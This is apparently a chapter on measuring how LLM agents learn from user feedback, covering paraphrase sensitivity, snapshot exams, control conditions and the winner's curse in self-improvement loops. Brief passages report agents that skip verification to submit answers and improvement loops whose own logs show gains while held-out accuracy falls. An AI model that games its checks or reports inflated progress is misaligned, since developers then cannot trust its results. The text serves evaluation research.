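An agent may fail a request that it handled correctly an hour earlier, even if the wording is identical. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, but results can change even without deliberate randomness. Li and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT, a stronger relative of OpenVLA that always chooses its best action, twice from the same 500 starting positions, and 4% of the outcomes differed because of small rounding differences on busy hardware. Because of a software bug, OpenVLA itself also ran the original instructions twice, and 8% of the 250 outcomes changed,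 although the overall score moved by only 2 points.

Random variation between runs can easily look like sensitivity to wording. Suppose an agent solves every task 80% of the time, however the customer phrases it. Two runs of the same task will still have different results 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If the developer runs each task once in each of five wordings, the agent will pass all five on only 33% of tasks (0.8⁵), so its worst-wording score will be 47 points below its mean. With 100 tasks, the average scores for the five types of wording will typically span about 9 points, even though wording has no effect on the agent.

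The remedy is to run the practised wording as many times as there are paraphrases. If the test has five paraphrases, the developer runs the practised wording five times, treats those runs as if they were five wordings, and calculates the same measures. Only the difference between the two sets of results can be attributed to wording. For pass^k, the developer should likewise compare success across five different wordings with success across five repeats of the practised wording.

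For flips, the correction has a simple form. Suppose a task succeeds with probability p in the old wording and q in the new one. Two runs in different wordings disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs in the same wording disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of these last two from the first leaves

excess flips = (p − q)²

If an agent passes a task 80% of the time with one wording and 50% of the time with another, the two results will differ 50% of the time. Chance accounts for 41 of those percentage points, and the change in wording accounts for the other 9, which are the excess flips. Excess flips don't cancel out when a rewording helps some tasks and hurts others, as differences in average score can.

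Li and colleagues also estimated how much of OpenVLA's drop in success was due to chance. At every step, they sampled four possible movements for the same paraphrase and used the one closest to the other three. This raised success from 47.6% to 58.0%, but that was still 27.6 points below the policy's score with the original sentences, so most of the drop was systematic.

### Did the agent learn the task or the wording?

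An agent's sensitivity to wording doesn't show what it learned from feedback, because it may have been just as sensitive before. The developer therefore has to test both wordings before and after learning. For the travel agent, the results might be:

| Same practice tasks (invented numbers) | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised wording | 60% | 84% | 24 points |
| New wording | 58% | 70% | 12 points |

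The transfer ratio, applied here to new wordings instead of new tasks, is 12/24, or 0.5, so half of the improvement depends on how the customer phrases the request.

Rewording cost the old agent 2 points and costs the new one 14. This increase of 12 points is exactly the part of the gain that failed to carry over, because

gain on practised wording − gain on new wording = loss from rewording after − loss from rewording before

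Learning has made the agent more sensitive to wording, but customers who use the new wording are still 12 points better off. If the developer reported only sensitivity, a useful update would look harmful.

Kim and colleagues' results allow the same calculation for real agents. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning with four different methods, all of which had used ALFWorld's own instruction templates. Before training, the model succeeded on 24.2% of the original instructions and 15.3% of the paraphrases. The table shows the gains in points, with the ratio to the gain on the original wording in brackets:

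| Training method | Original wording | All 29 paraphrase types | Only the action reworded | Objects renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 61.8 | 34.5 (0.56) | 51.0 (0.83) | 6.2 (0.10) |
| GRPO | 51.6 | 35.6 (0.69) | 45.9 (0.89) | 15.3 (0.30) |
| GiGPO | 71.6 | 46.5 (0.65) | 66.7 (0.93) | 7.7 (0.11) |
| StraTA | 67.9 | 47.2 (0.70) | 67.1 (0.99) | 10.6 (0.16) |

The ratio averaged about 0.65, but few of these paraphrases came close to that figure. Nearly all of the improvement survived when the action was reworded, but very little survived when "book" was replaced with "novel". The PPO agent also lost its lead over the GRPO agent, going from 10 points ahead on the original instructions to 1 point behind on the paraphrases.

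The trained models could still match synonyms to objects. When Kim and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter models a list of all 82 object names and asked which one a synonym referred to, they were right nearly 80% of the time, about as often as before training. But in the household tasks, when the target object was in view, the trained agents took it at over 90% of steps if the instruction used its usual name and at only 20% to 56% if it used a synonym. A vocabulary quiz would not have revealed this problem because it doesn't require the agent to act.

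Five prompted models without this training, ranging from 7 to 24 billion parameters, also scored lower on the paraphrases, with relative drops of 21% to 46%. The trained agents of both sizes had drops of 32% to 52%. Because these ranges overlap, a large drop alone is poor evidence that training caused it.

The most harmful type of rewording varies by system. Changing sentence structure had little effect in ALFWorld but hurt OpenVLA the most, lowering its performance by 48.0 points, compared with 28.8 for typos and casing changes and 14.8 for word substitutions. Li and colleagues had instructed their paraphrasing model to preserve every object, so their set provides little evidence about the effect of renaming objects.

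### Rules that depend on recognising a request

Some updates change only the code around the model. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) show how rewording can affect such code. Their agent manages a procurement project over 44 turns of conversation, while the user requests steps out of order, cancels one and asks about others already finished. An attempt succeeds only if the agent does each required step exactly once and does nothing else.

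The plain agent had to keep track of the project from the conversation. A second version also received an accurate checklist at every turn. A third had a "directive gate", a program that works out which step the user means and adds an instruction such as "already done". The fourth had an "enforcement gate", which adds the same instruction and also blocks forbidden actions. The user's requests normally came from templates. In one test, a model kept out of the rest of the study rewrote them all, with these results on 64 projects:

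| Version | Template wording | Rewritten | Lead over plain agent, template | Lead over plain agent, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 41% | 50% | | |
| Checklist | 62% | 61% | 21 points | 11 points |
| Directive gate | 92% | 58% | 51 points | 8 points |
| Enforcement gate | 100% | 78% | 59 points | 28 points |

The plain agent's rise is small enough to be chance. The gates did worse because both use a language model to match each request to a step, and the share of turns it matched correctly fell from 100% to nearly 98%. Over 44 turns, this means about one wrong match per project. The gate might then mark a step as done when the user is still waiting for it, and an agent that follows the gate will skip that step.

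These gates did not come from user feedback, but a developer could easily add similar ones after repeated complaints. Suppose the travel agent is given a rule to check the fare conditions whenever a customer asks for a refund. If the rule depends on recognising the word "refund", the agent will skip the check when someone asks, "Can I get my money back?" Memory has a similar weakness. PAHF, described earlier, retrieves the notes closest in meaning to the request, so a paraphrase may retrieve different ones. An evaluator who records which notes the agent retrieved can tell whether it misapplied a lesson or never found it.

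The enforcement gate still did best on the rewritten requests. A developer who tested it only on templates would be right to keep it, but would expect about twice the benefit it gives on rewritten requests.

### Practising on more than one wording

Li and colleagues also tried to repair OpenVLA by training it further on the same recorded movements, with each instruction replaced by one of 21 paraphrases of the task. As a control, they gave another copy the same amount of extra training on the original sentences. Its success rates on the bowl tasks were:

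| Version | Original sentences | General rephrasings | Conversational style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | 85.6% | 47.6% | 57.6% |
| Trained on paraphrases | 81.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| Trained on original sentences | 82.8% | 50.8% | 56.4% |

The general rephrasings were part of the training, so only the last column tests wordings that neither copy was trained on. Extra training alone did not improve the control copy's score in that column, which shows that the variety of wordings made the difference. A developer could do the same with user corrections by pairing each one with several wordings of the request that led to it. The test would then need wordings that were not used in training.

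An agent's score can also stay stable under rephrasing because the agent ignores the request. To check for this, Li and colleagues gave the policies the instruction for a different task and counted how often they still completed the one that belonged to the scene. On tasks of putting a named grocery item in a basket, OpenVLA-OFT completed the scene's task 98.0% of the time with the right name and 96.4% with the wrong one. Paraphrases barely affected it there because the scene alone was usually enough to identify the task. The repaired OpenVLA passed this check, completing the scene's task only 2.8% of the time when given the instruction for a different one.

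A travel-booking agent that always books a customer's usual trip would also pass a test that only rephrases requests. Its developer should therefore include pairs of requests that differ in one important detail, such as Porto instead of Lisbon, and check that the booking changes with the request.

### When the new wording really is harder

A lower score on reworded requests may only show that the new wordings are harder to understand. Testing the old version of the agent on the same wordings partly addresses this objection. If the new wordings were equally hard for any agent, the old travel agent would have struggled with them too, but it lost only 2 points.

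The comparison can still mislead if some paraphrases ask for something else. Suppose that a share b of them do, and that the agent gains nothing on these. Even if everything it learned carries over to the valid ones, the ratio will then be only

highest possible ratio = 1 − b

This limit is 0.68 if 32% of paraphrases are invalid, the share that Li and colleagues' reader rejected, and 0.97 at Kim and colleagues' rate of 2.7%. If 32% of the travel agent's paraphrases were invalid in this way, its ratio of 0.5 would correspond to about 0.74 on the valid ones.

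It is better to have people mark the invalid pairs and recalculate the scores without them. When Li and colleagues did this, OpenVLA's drop in score on the bowl tasks shrank only from 38.0 to 35.7 points, so paraphrases that changed the meaning explain little of the drop. On another group of tasks, where only the instruction shows which goal the robot should pursue, OpenVLA lost 55.8 points on the invalid paraphrases and 31.8 on the valid ones, as one would expect if it sometimes followed the changed instruction.

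Other requests have no single correct outcome. One of Kim and colleagues' rewordings asks whether the book is on the side table yet, and an agent that answers "no" has arguably done what the user wanted. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave agents folders of public-service records and told them to look at the files and "see what needs doing". The agents wrote something or set themselves a task in about 19% of runs, compared with 86% when the prompt asked for a short summary file. In about a third of the runs with the vague prompt, the agent mentioned in its written reasoning that it needed an instruction.

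The vague prompt isn't a paraphrase of the request for a summary, so the 67-point gap doesn't measure sensitivity to wording. Vague requests need a separate test in which a sensible clarifying question counts as a correct first step and the person or program playing the user can answer that question. Zhang and colleagues likewise recommend that an agent ask for clarification when a request doesn't match one particular step.

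Synonyms can be difficult for an agent even when their meaning is clear. An ALFWorld agent sees only the parts of the house it has explored, so if the user wants a "novel" and the agent has found a book, an object labelled "novel" might still be in a closed drawer. Kim and colleagues wrote a small program that estimates this risk and, once it is low enough, replaces the user's word with the closest label seen so far. With no further training, the GiGPO agent's success with renamed objects rose from 12.1% to 57.6%, so the agent already had enough information to avoid much of the loss.

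How much the remaining loss matters depends on what users call things. Kim and colleagues deliberately kept rare synonyms, such as "cackleberry" for an egg, to see how far understanding extends. A travel company would learn more by weighting each wording by how often it appears in real requests and reporting the rare wordings separately.

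## Examining an agent again and again as it learns

The tests described so far compare an agent before and after learning. If the agent keeps learning, the result depends on when the developer runs the second test. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming problems and rewarded it whenever its code passed an automatic check. Its success rate rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 training steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. A developer who ran the second test at step 50 would have missed the later drop.

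This was a single run, and the score measures performance on the kind of problem the model trained on, so it isn't evidence about held-out tasks. But Lin found the same rise and fall in shorter runs with several random seeds and two model sizes. An agent that learns from users may decline more gradually, as outdated or contradictory notes build up in its memory. A before-and-after test won't show when the decline began.

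### The snapshot procedure

The remedy is to repeat the held-out test on a schedule. Each time, the developer examines a *snapshot*, a frozen copy of the agent with its memory, which cannot learn during the exam:

1. Set the exam tasks aside and examine the original agent before it receives any feedback.
2. Let the agent learn from a fixed number of practice tasks, such as 50. Counting tasks works better than counting days, because a busy week may bring ten times as much feedback as a quiet one.
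3. Pause the agent and copy everything that feedback can change: the weights, the instructions, the surrounding code, the memory and the index for searching it. If the agent is in training, save the training program's internal state too, so that training can resume exactly where it stopped.
4. In the copy, switch off training, instruction rewriting and memory writing. Leave memory reading on, because the agent's lessons may be stored there.
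5. Start every exam task from this same copy in a reset environment, and score it by an independent outcome. Otherwise the agent could learn something from the first exam task and use it on the second.
6. Delete the exam transcripts, restore the live agent, and check that its memory and weights match those saved in step 3.
7. Resume learning and repeat.

Some agents write notes to themselves during a long task and would do badly if all writing were banned. The developer can give them a temporary memory and delete it after each task. The developer also has to decide whether the agent may ask the user questions. PAHF's exams don't allow questions, so the agent has to rely on its memory. In real use it could ask, and even an agent with no memory might then do well, but it would bother the user every time. Liang and colleagues therefore also record the share of learning tasks in which the user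 had to give any feedback.

An agent that learns quickly needs to be tested often. In Lin's 20-step training runs, the collapse typically began around step 17, so a check at the end of each run came too late to prevent it.

Separate exams require extra testing, so many benchmarks instead score the agent's first attempt at each new practice task and only then let it learn from that task. The agent can't have memorised a task it has never seen, but the task comes from the practice sequence rather than a separate held-out set, and it may be a near-copy of an earlier one. Each score also comes from a different task, so scores may rise only because the later tasks are easier.

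### What the series measures

The simplest measures describe how fast the agent learns. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn2Play Bench*, had agents play 20 new text games with hidden rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and hard work doesn't, so general knowledge is of little use. Agents played each game five or ten times, and the study used two measures of improvement:

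learning gain = average score in the last k rounds − average score in the first k rounds

learning slope = slope of the straight line that best fits all the scores

Here k is 2 for five rounds and 3 for ten. Both measures can hide early learning. With the model Kimi K3, EvoTest, which rewrites the agent's guiding prompt between rounds, averaged 48.0 points, the same as keeping the full record of earlier rounds. But the learning gain was 1.8 for EvoTest and 16.9 for the full record. The same model with no memory between rounds averaged 31.9, so EvoTest clearly helped. Most of the improvement may have come right after the first round, or EvoTest may have helped for some reason other than learning. The developer would have to look at the whole curve to find out.

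Transfer and forgetting require separate scores for each kind of task. Suppose the travel agent practises bookings, then changes to bookings, then refunds, and its developer examines it on held-out tasks of all three kinds each time:

| Snapshot (invented numbers) | Bookings | Changes | Refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| After practising bookings | 74% | 46% | 31% |
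| After practising changes | 70% | 68% | 38% |
| After practising refunds | 61% | 66% | 62% |

Transfer to tasks not yet practised, or *forward transfer*, is the average over the later kinds of

score on a kind just before practising it − score on it before any learning

For changes this is 6 points and for refunds 8, an average of 7. Loss on tasks once mastered, or *forgetting*, is the average over the earlier kinds of

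score on a kind just after practising it − score on it at the end

The agent lost 13 points on bookings and 2 on changes, an average loss of 7.5 points. A single average over all the tasks would have risen at every exam and hidden the decline in bookings.

Some studies measure forgetting from the highest score in the series instead. This exaggerates forgetting, because the highest of several scores is partly luck. Suppose an agent never changes and has an even chance of solving each of 100 tasks. Over five exams, its best score will exceed its last by nearly 6 points on average. Lin measured a gap of about 17 points between the peak and the end of each short run, and some of that gap is probably luck.

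If a user's preferences change, an old answer becomes wrong even though the agent has forgotten nothing. The relevant measure is

adjustment = score under the new preferences after new feedback − score under them just before that feedback

When Kate switches from tea to coffee, the exam should count coffee as correct from that day. It should also test preferences she still has, in case the agent discards those when it learns about the coffee.

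### Control conditions

A rising curve shows that scores improved, but not that feedback caused it. To find the cause, the developer can run several copies of the agent that start from the same version and practise on the same tasks in the same order:

| Copy | Held-out score (invented) | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 50% | The tasks or websites became easier |
| Same extra computation, no feedback | 53% | Extra practice or reflection was enough |
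| Shuffled feedback | 52% | Any feedback would have helped, whatever its content |
| User feedback | 58% | |
| True outcome | 66% | The learning method is too weak to use good feedback |

The copy without learning is essential because scores can change a good deal even when the agent learns nothing. In the game experiments, Claude Opus 5 with no memory between rounds had a learning gain of −5.1 points. A method that gained 11 points with the same model would therefore beat this control by about 16 points.

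The second copy gets as many model calls or training steps as the real learner, but no user feedback. It might retry its practice tasks and write notes on its own attempts. OpenVLA's extra training on the original sentences was a similar control. In the invented results, feedback added 5 points (58 − 53), and extra computation added the other 3.

For the third copy, the developer attaches each user reaction to a different task, keeping the same mix of praise and corrections. Shuffling feedback between customers is especially useful for personal agents. If Kate's agent does almost as well with another customer's corrections, it has mainly learned general habits. Shuffled feedback can fill the memory with false notes and make the agent worse, so a large lead for the agent with real feedback doesn't prove that the feedback was valuable.

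The last copy uses the same learning method but learns from the state of the booking database instead of from what customers say. It gained 13 points over the copy with extra computation, while the copy that learned from user feedback gained 5. The method could therefore achieve much more with better feedback.

### Two exams and a change of preferences

PAHF's test comes closest to the snapshot procedure, although it has only two exams. It has four phases:

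1. The agent starts with an empty memory and goes through each simulated user's practice scenarios several times, with feedback.
2. It takes an exam with the same users but new instructions and objects. It receives no feedback.
3. The practice scenarios return, but the users' preferences have changed, and the agent receives feedback again.
4. It takes a second exam with the new preferences, again without feedback.

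The exam scenarios are truly held out, though the users are not. The household test has 40 users with 30 scenarios each per phase, and the shopping test has 20 users with 45 each. Liang and colleagues compared the full agent with one that could only ask questions beforehand, one that learned only from corrections, and one without memory:

| Agent | Household, first exam | Household, second exam | Shopping, first exam | Shopping, second exam |
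|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| PAHF (both) | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household test, PAHF's score stayed almost the same after the preferences changed, but this overstates how well PAHF adjusted. The agent without memory gained 12.5 points without learning anything, so the new preferences must have been easier to satisfy by guessing. PAHF's lead over that agent shrank from 38 points to 24.

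The agent that could only ask questions fell 9 points below the one with no memory. Once it had written down a preference, it stopped asking about it, so it kept following outdated notes. If testing had stopped after the first exam, it would have finished 22 points ahead of the agent with no memory.

In the shopping test, the same agent improved by 22 points between exams, and every agent with memory did much better the second time. This may be partly because they had a second round of practice. The four phases don't show how much of the improvement came from extra practice and how much from adjusting to the new preferences, because there is no exam between the change of preferences and the new feedback. Adding one would take little work, since the developer could give the snapshot from phase 2 the same exam with the new correct answers.

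### Tasks that are only later in the sequence

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, compared learning through memory with learning through weights. They used 109 tasks in four environments: a software library, AppWorld's file system, ScienceWorld's measurement tasks and a financial database. At each task, a 9-billion-parameter model made 16 attempts that counted towards its score, and only then learned from them. The feedback came from automatic graders. Average success over the whole sequence was:

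| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| No learning | 28.8% |
| Weights, by reinforcement learning | 37.0% |
| Weights, by imitating a copy that saw a successful attempt or feedback | 27.1% |
| Memory, best of four versions | 49.4% |
| Memory and reinforcement learning, best version | 51.6% |

The memory consisted of complete records of earlier attempts, placed before each new task. In AppWorld, keeping only successful attempts worked better than also keeping failures (about 78% compared with 63% to 67%). An agent that learns from thanks and complaints can't always tell which attempts succeeded, so it may not match this result.

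Memory also led the agent to take shortcuts. On the database tasks, it increasingly submitted an answer without first running a query to check it. It solved slightly more tasks but also submitted more wrong answers. Adding reinforcement learning restored much of the checking. An evaluator who records such habits at each exam can notice the problem even while the success rate is rising.

Mirtaheri and colleagues ran every version on five random orders of the tasks, which proved necessary. One memory version in ScienceWorld averaged 46.1% with a standard error of 5.9 points, so its score on a single order typically differed from the average by about 13 points.

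None of these tasks was truly held out, and some were probably close to earlier ones. Choosing AppWorld tasks by app would normally include all three variants of each scenario. If the 21 file tasks make up seven complete scenarios, 14 of them come after a near-copy, whatever the order. The gains are good evidence that an agent can improve at a familiar kind of work, but weaker evidence about new kinds.

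Li and colleagues tested the effect of such similarity by having agents play ten rounds of the same game, either with nothing changed or with new characters, objects or layouts under the same hidden rule. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per round when nothing changed and by 2.2 when the details changed. Claude Opus 5 improved by 4.1 and 3.5. Some of the weaker agents had remembered the position of a good choice on a menu and kept choosing that position after the menu changed. The changed rounds were still instances of a familiar game, so they too were held out only in the sense that they came later in the sequence.

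StreamBench (2024) also tests agents on a stream of inputs with feedback, and MemoryBench (2025) studies learning from accumulated user feedback. *Benchmarking In-context Experiential Learning Through Repeated Product Recommendations* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) says that StreamBench doesn't include multi-turn conversations, and introduces a benchmark in which an agent questions simulated customers and recommends products. The benchmark can keep the same customer and change the products, to test whether the agent learns what that person likes, or keep the same products and change the customers, to test whether it learns how the products compare. The frontier models of the time generally failed to improve meaningfully from one recommendation to the next.

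The longest jobs are in *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which has 120 tasks from 89 professional roles. Each task has five levels, and the agent must pass each level to reach the next. The agent's weights stay fixed, but it keeps its notes throughout. In one task, an engineer's list of bug fixes from level 1 is needed again in level 2. The benchmark's team tested 17 combinations of a model and agent software in two trials. In one, agents had a single chance at each level, and in the other, they got a hint about the kind of mistake and a second chance if they failed. The share of levels passed was a median of 5.3 points higher in the trial with second chances. The best combination, Claude Code with Opus 5, went from 42.2% to 47.7%.

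This doesn't measure learning from feedback, because a second chance would help even without a hint. The decline across levels is also hard to interpret. With a single chance, Opus 5 passed level 1 in 79% of tasks and all five levels in 20%, but the share cannot rise from one level to the next, because a failure ends the task. Among the tasks that reached each level, it passed 62% at level 2 and 80% at level 5. This increase doesn't show learning either, because the tasks it found hardest had already ended.

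The team suggests a better comparison, with a second copy of the agent whose memory is erased before each task. The benchmark can also start an agent at a later level and supply the files from earlier levels, so a developer could give level 4 both to an agent that had worked through levels 1 to 3 and to one that had received only the files. The later levels would still not be held out, but any difference between the two agents' results would come from what the first agent remembered.

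### Many sessions with the same user

A personal agent may need several conversations to learn what a user likes. Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Preferences Through Interaction for Long-Term Collaboration*, simulated 100 users, each with three preferences about how an agent should help, such as short answers or step-by-step explanations. Each user worked through 20 problems from each of five collections, one problem per session. After a session, the agent wrote down what it had learned about the user. At every session, the study compared it with an agent without memory:

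effect of memory at session i = score with memory at session i − score without memory at session i

With Llama-3.3-70B, users had to restate their preferences less and less often compared with the control, with most of the improvement in the first five sessions. The effect on solving problems was more erratic and sometimes close to zero. A smaller model, Qwen-2.5-7B, solved slightly fewer problems with memory than without (35.2% compared with 36.2%) until further training taught it to take better notes. The simulated users refused help that came in the wrong style, so part of any gain in solved problems follows from that rule. Real users can often use a good answer even if they dislike its format.

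Mehri and colleagues also gave an agent the users' true preferences from the start, expecting it to set an upper limit. The agents with memory came close to it and sometimes did better, so a control like this does not always set an upper limit. They apparently did so well because their notes included when a preference applied and how to satisfy it.

In a further study, 19 people each completed three sessions with both kinds of agent. They followed preferences chosen for the study and either worked only on coding or on a mixture of writing, maths and coding. The median number of turns per conversation was:

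| Agent | First session | Third session |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, with memory | 8 | 6 |
| Coding, without memory | 8 | 10 |
| Mixed tasks, with memory | 6 | 4 |
| Mixed tasks, without memory | 8 | 8 |

By the third session, the agent with memory needed four fewer turns in both groups. But in the mixed group it already needed two fewer turns in the first session, when it had nothing to remember, so only the other two can reflect learning. Participants felt that personalisation worked less well across different kinds of task. These differences are encouraging but uncertain, because the study had 19 people and three sessions.

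Both studies used new problems in every session, but the agent kept learning throughout, so the problems came later in the sequence but were not held out. To turn the simulation into a held-out test, the developer could save a snapshot of the agent after sessions 0, 5, 10 and 20 and test all four snapshots on the same unused problems.

### Going back to an earlier snapshot

Saved snapshots also let a developer undo learning that has gone wrong. Lin restarted training from three points of the long run described above. From step 50, near the peak, the model solved 81% of problems after 20 more steps. From step 100, when its score was already falling, it recovered to 77%, but from step 150 it ended at zero. In a longer experiment, Lin trained the model in ten short runs. Each run started from the previous run's best version and stopped soon after the point where the previous run had peaked.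 The final success rate averaged 22.2%, compared with 11.8% when each run started from the previous run's final version. The uncertainty ranges overlap, with only three repetitions of one method and five of the other.

When Lin combined early stopping with a different reinforcement learning method, two of three repetitions beat that method alone, but the third's score still fell to zero in its last run. Good scores so far therefore don't guarantee a good score after the next update, and the developer has to examine the version that will serve users. If the developer picks that version because of its exam score, the exam tasks become a selection set, and the developer needs fresh tasks to measure the version's accuracy.

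## How a loop's own score overstates its progress

A developer who keeps the snapshot with the best exam score is doing by hand what most improvement loops do automatically. One generation of such a loop runs like this:

1. A program, usually a language model, reads some of the current version's failures and proposes several changes, called candidates.
2. The loop scores each candidate on the selection set, where it has already scored the current version.
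3. If the best candidate beats the current version, it becomes the new current version. Otherwise nothing changes.
4. The next generation starts, usually with the same selection set.

The scores in the loop's log can only rise, because the loop never keeps a candidate with a lower score. Two measures show how far the log is from the truth:

inflation = a version's score on the selection set − its accuracy on held-out tasks

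overstatement = gain measured on the selection set − held-out gain

In the first set of invented results, the travel agent's inflation rose from 2 points (52% against 50%) to 16 (74% against 58%), an overstatement of 14 points. The overstatement is a fairer measure of the loop's effect than the final inflation, because it allows for a selection set that was unusually easy or hard from the start.

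### Why the best of several looks too good

As in the earlier example of twenty rewritten instructions, a candidate can win by luck even when none is better than the old version. When some candidates are better, picking the highest score still favours lucky ones as well as good ones, so the winner's measured gain is too high on average, a bias statisticians call the winner's curse.

Hu and Tang turned the argument into a model:

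measured gain of a candidate = its true gain + shared error + its own error

The shared error arises because the loop compares all the candidates with the same current version. If that version was unlucky on the selection tasks, every candidate looks better than it is. On a fresh selection set, this error is as likely to help as to hurt, so it adds nothing on average. The candidate's own error is what misleads the choice among candidates. Assuming that all these quantities follow normal distributions, the model needs the following symbols:

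- K is the number of candidates.
- s is the true spread, the standard deviation of the candidates' true gains.
- n is the number of tasks in the selection set.
- v is the noise per task between candidates, defined as half the variance of the difference between two candidates' results. If two equally good candidates get different results on 10% of tasks, v is 0.05.
- e = √(v/n) is the typical size of a candidate's own error.
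- σ = √(s² + e²) is the spread of the measured gains, apart from the shared error.
- h² = s²/σ² is the share of the measured variation that is real.
- κ is the average value of the highest of K random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen.

The winner's measured lead over the average candidate is σκ on average. Only the share h² of that lead is real, and the rest is

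overstatement = (1 − h²) · σ · κ

Animal breeders use a similar equation to predict how much of a selected parent's advantage its offspring will inherit.

Suppose the travel agent's loop proposes four candidates at a time, with a true spread of 3 points and v = 0.05:

| In points, rounded | 16 selection tasks | 256 selection tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A candidate's own error, e | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| Spread of measured gains, σ | 6.3 | 3.3 |
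| Real share, h² | 22% | 82% |
| Winner's measured lead over the average candidate | 6.5 | 3.4 |
| Winner's real lead | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Overstatement | 5.1 | 0.6 |

The larger set gives a more accurate score and helps the loop pick a better candidate. With 16 candidates and 16 tasks, the winner's real lead would grow to 2.5 points, but the overstatement would grow to 8.7 points.

The formula covers the best-scoring candidate whether or not the loop keeps it. Keeping only candidates that beat the current version adds more bias when most proposals are harmful. Suppose a single candidate is truly 5.6 points worse than the current version, and the measurement error is also typically 5.6 points. The loop will keep this candidate only 16% of the time, when the error is large enough to make it score higher than the current version. In those cases its score is about 8.5 points too high on average,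 so the loop records an average gain of about 3 points even though performance fell by 5.6.

### What the preregistered runs confirmed

Hu and Tang tested loops in which two small language models, the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, rewrote their own instructions. The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types) and GSM8K (grade-school maths). Each loop started from a single sentence, such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 generations, the model received the current instruction and four failures, then wrote four new versions of the instruction. Each task had 600 held-out items.

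The first runs were exploratory, with three repetitions per setting. They also had a flaw, because the examples of failures came from the selection set, so a larger set gave the model more varied failures to learn from. Hu and Tang then wrote down five hypotheses and a plan for testing them, and ran the loops again with eight repetitions, new held-out items and a separate pool of failures. They finished this preregistration before the first run, although they completed the analysis script ten minutes after the start, when 16 of the 336 runs had ended. With the simple rule of keeping any candidate that scores higher, known as the greedy rule, the results in points were:

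| Model and task | Held-out gain, 16 items | Final inflation, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items | Final inflation, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

With the larger selection set, inflation fell to between 1 and 5 points. The drop was statistically significant in three settings and just short of significant on Banking77. On Banking77, the loops with 16 items raised their own scores by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, so a developer reading the log would have wrongly concluded that the loops were making steady progress.

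The hypothesis that a larger selection set leads to better instructions held on TREC but not on GSM8K. A third hypothesis, that loops with 16 items hurt performance on Banking77, failed. Those loops lost an average of 5.4 points in the exploratory runs but showed no clear loss in the new runs.

### Stricter rules for keeping a change

An obvious remedy is to demand a larger lead before keeping a candidate. The model even gives the best threshold for a single decision. If the average proposal has a true gain of μ, which is negative when most proposals do harm, and the candidates' errors are independent, the loop should keep the winner only if

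measured gain > −μ · e²/s²

With μ = −2 points and the values from the example, the threshold is about 7 points with 16 tasks and 0.4 with 256.

The last two preregistered hypotheses concerned such rules. One, the calibrated gate, took μ and s from earlier runs on the same task and applied a version of this threshold that allows for the shared error. Another, select-then-confirm, picked the winner on half of the selection set and kept it only if it also beat the current version on the other half. With 16 items, the calibrated gate ended 2.1 points below the greedy rule in held-out gain, with a 95% interval from 4.3 points below to 0.1 above. Select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below, which could be chance. Requiring a significant result on McNemar's test did much worse on TREC, ending 7.4 points below the greedy rule with the smaller model and 12.3 below with the larger one, where it accepted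 only one change in eight runs.

The rules did better on isolated decisions. In an exploratory analysis that drew fresh selection items each time, the average greedy decision with 16 items lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points, while the average decision by the calibrated gate raised it by 0.28. This was mainly because the gate accepted changes in 8% of cases, compared with 44% for the greedy rule. In a whole run, accepting so few changes can also block the large improvements available at the start, when the instruction is only one sentence.

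Reusing the selection set may also make the greedy rule stricter than it looks. Once the loop accepts a version that scored well by luck, later candidates have to beat that inflated score. Hu and Tang call this lock-in, and their data are consistent with it but don't prove it. In one exploratory setting, they drew new selection items for every generation. The loop accepted twice as many changes but ended with a smaller held-out gain, 14.4 points compared with 21.3.

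### Harmful proposals and two prompt optimisers

In another exploratory analysis, Hu and Tang scored every candidate on the held-out items, including those the loop rejected. On TREC, 75% to 100% of the first rewrites improved on the starting sentence. After the first generation, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version, depending on the model and task, and the average change ranged from −0.2 to −13.5 points. Using a stronger model to write the proposals made little difference. After its first improvement, a loop therefore tests mostly harmful changes, and this is when selection by luck matters most.

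For changes accepted in the first generation with 16 items, the model predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points, including an allowance for the extra bias from acceptance. The measured average was 9.1. Predictions for single settings were much less accurate. On Banking77, for example, the model predicted 7.0 points and the measured average was 12.9, though from only four accepted changes. The model doesn't cover later generations, because by then the loop has reused the selection set. In the preregistered runs with 16 items, the inflation added since the start averaged 7.6 points over the first three generations and 13.6 over the last ten.

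Hu and Tang also examined GEPA, the prompt optimiser described earlier, and MIPROv2, which proposes a fixed collection of instructions and searches it for the one that scores best. The newer Qwen3.5-4B did the tasks, and a 27-billion-parameter model wrote the instructions. The average results of five runs, in points, were:

| Optimiser and task | Selection gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 16 items | Selection gain, 256 items | Held-out gain, 256 items |
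|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
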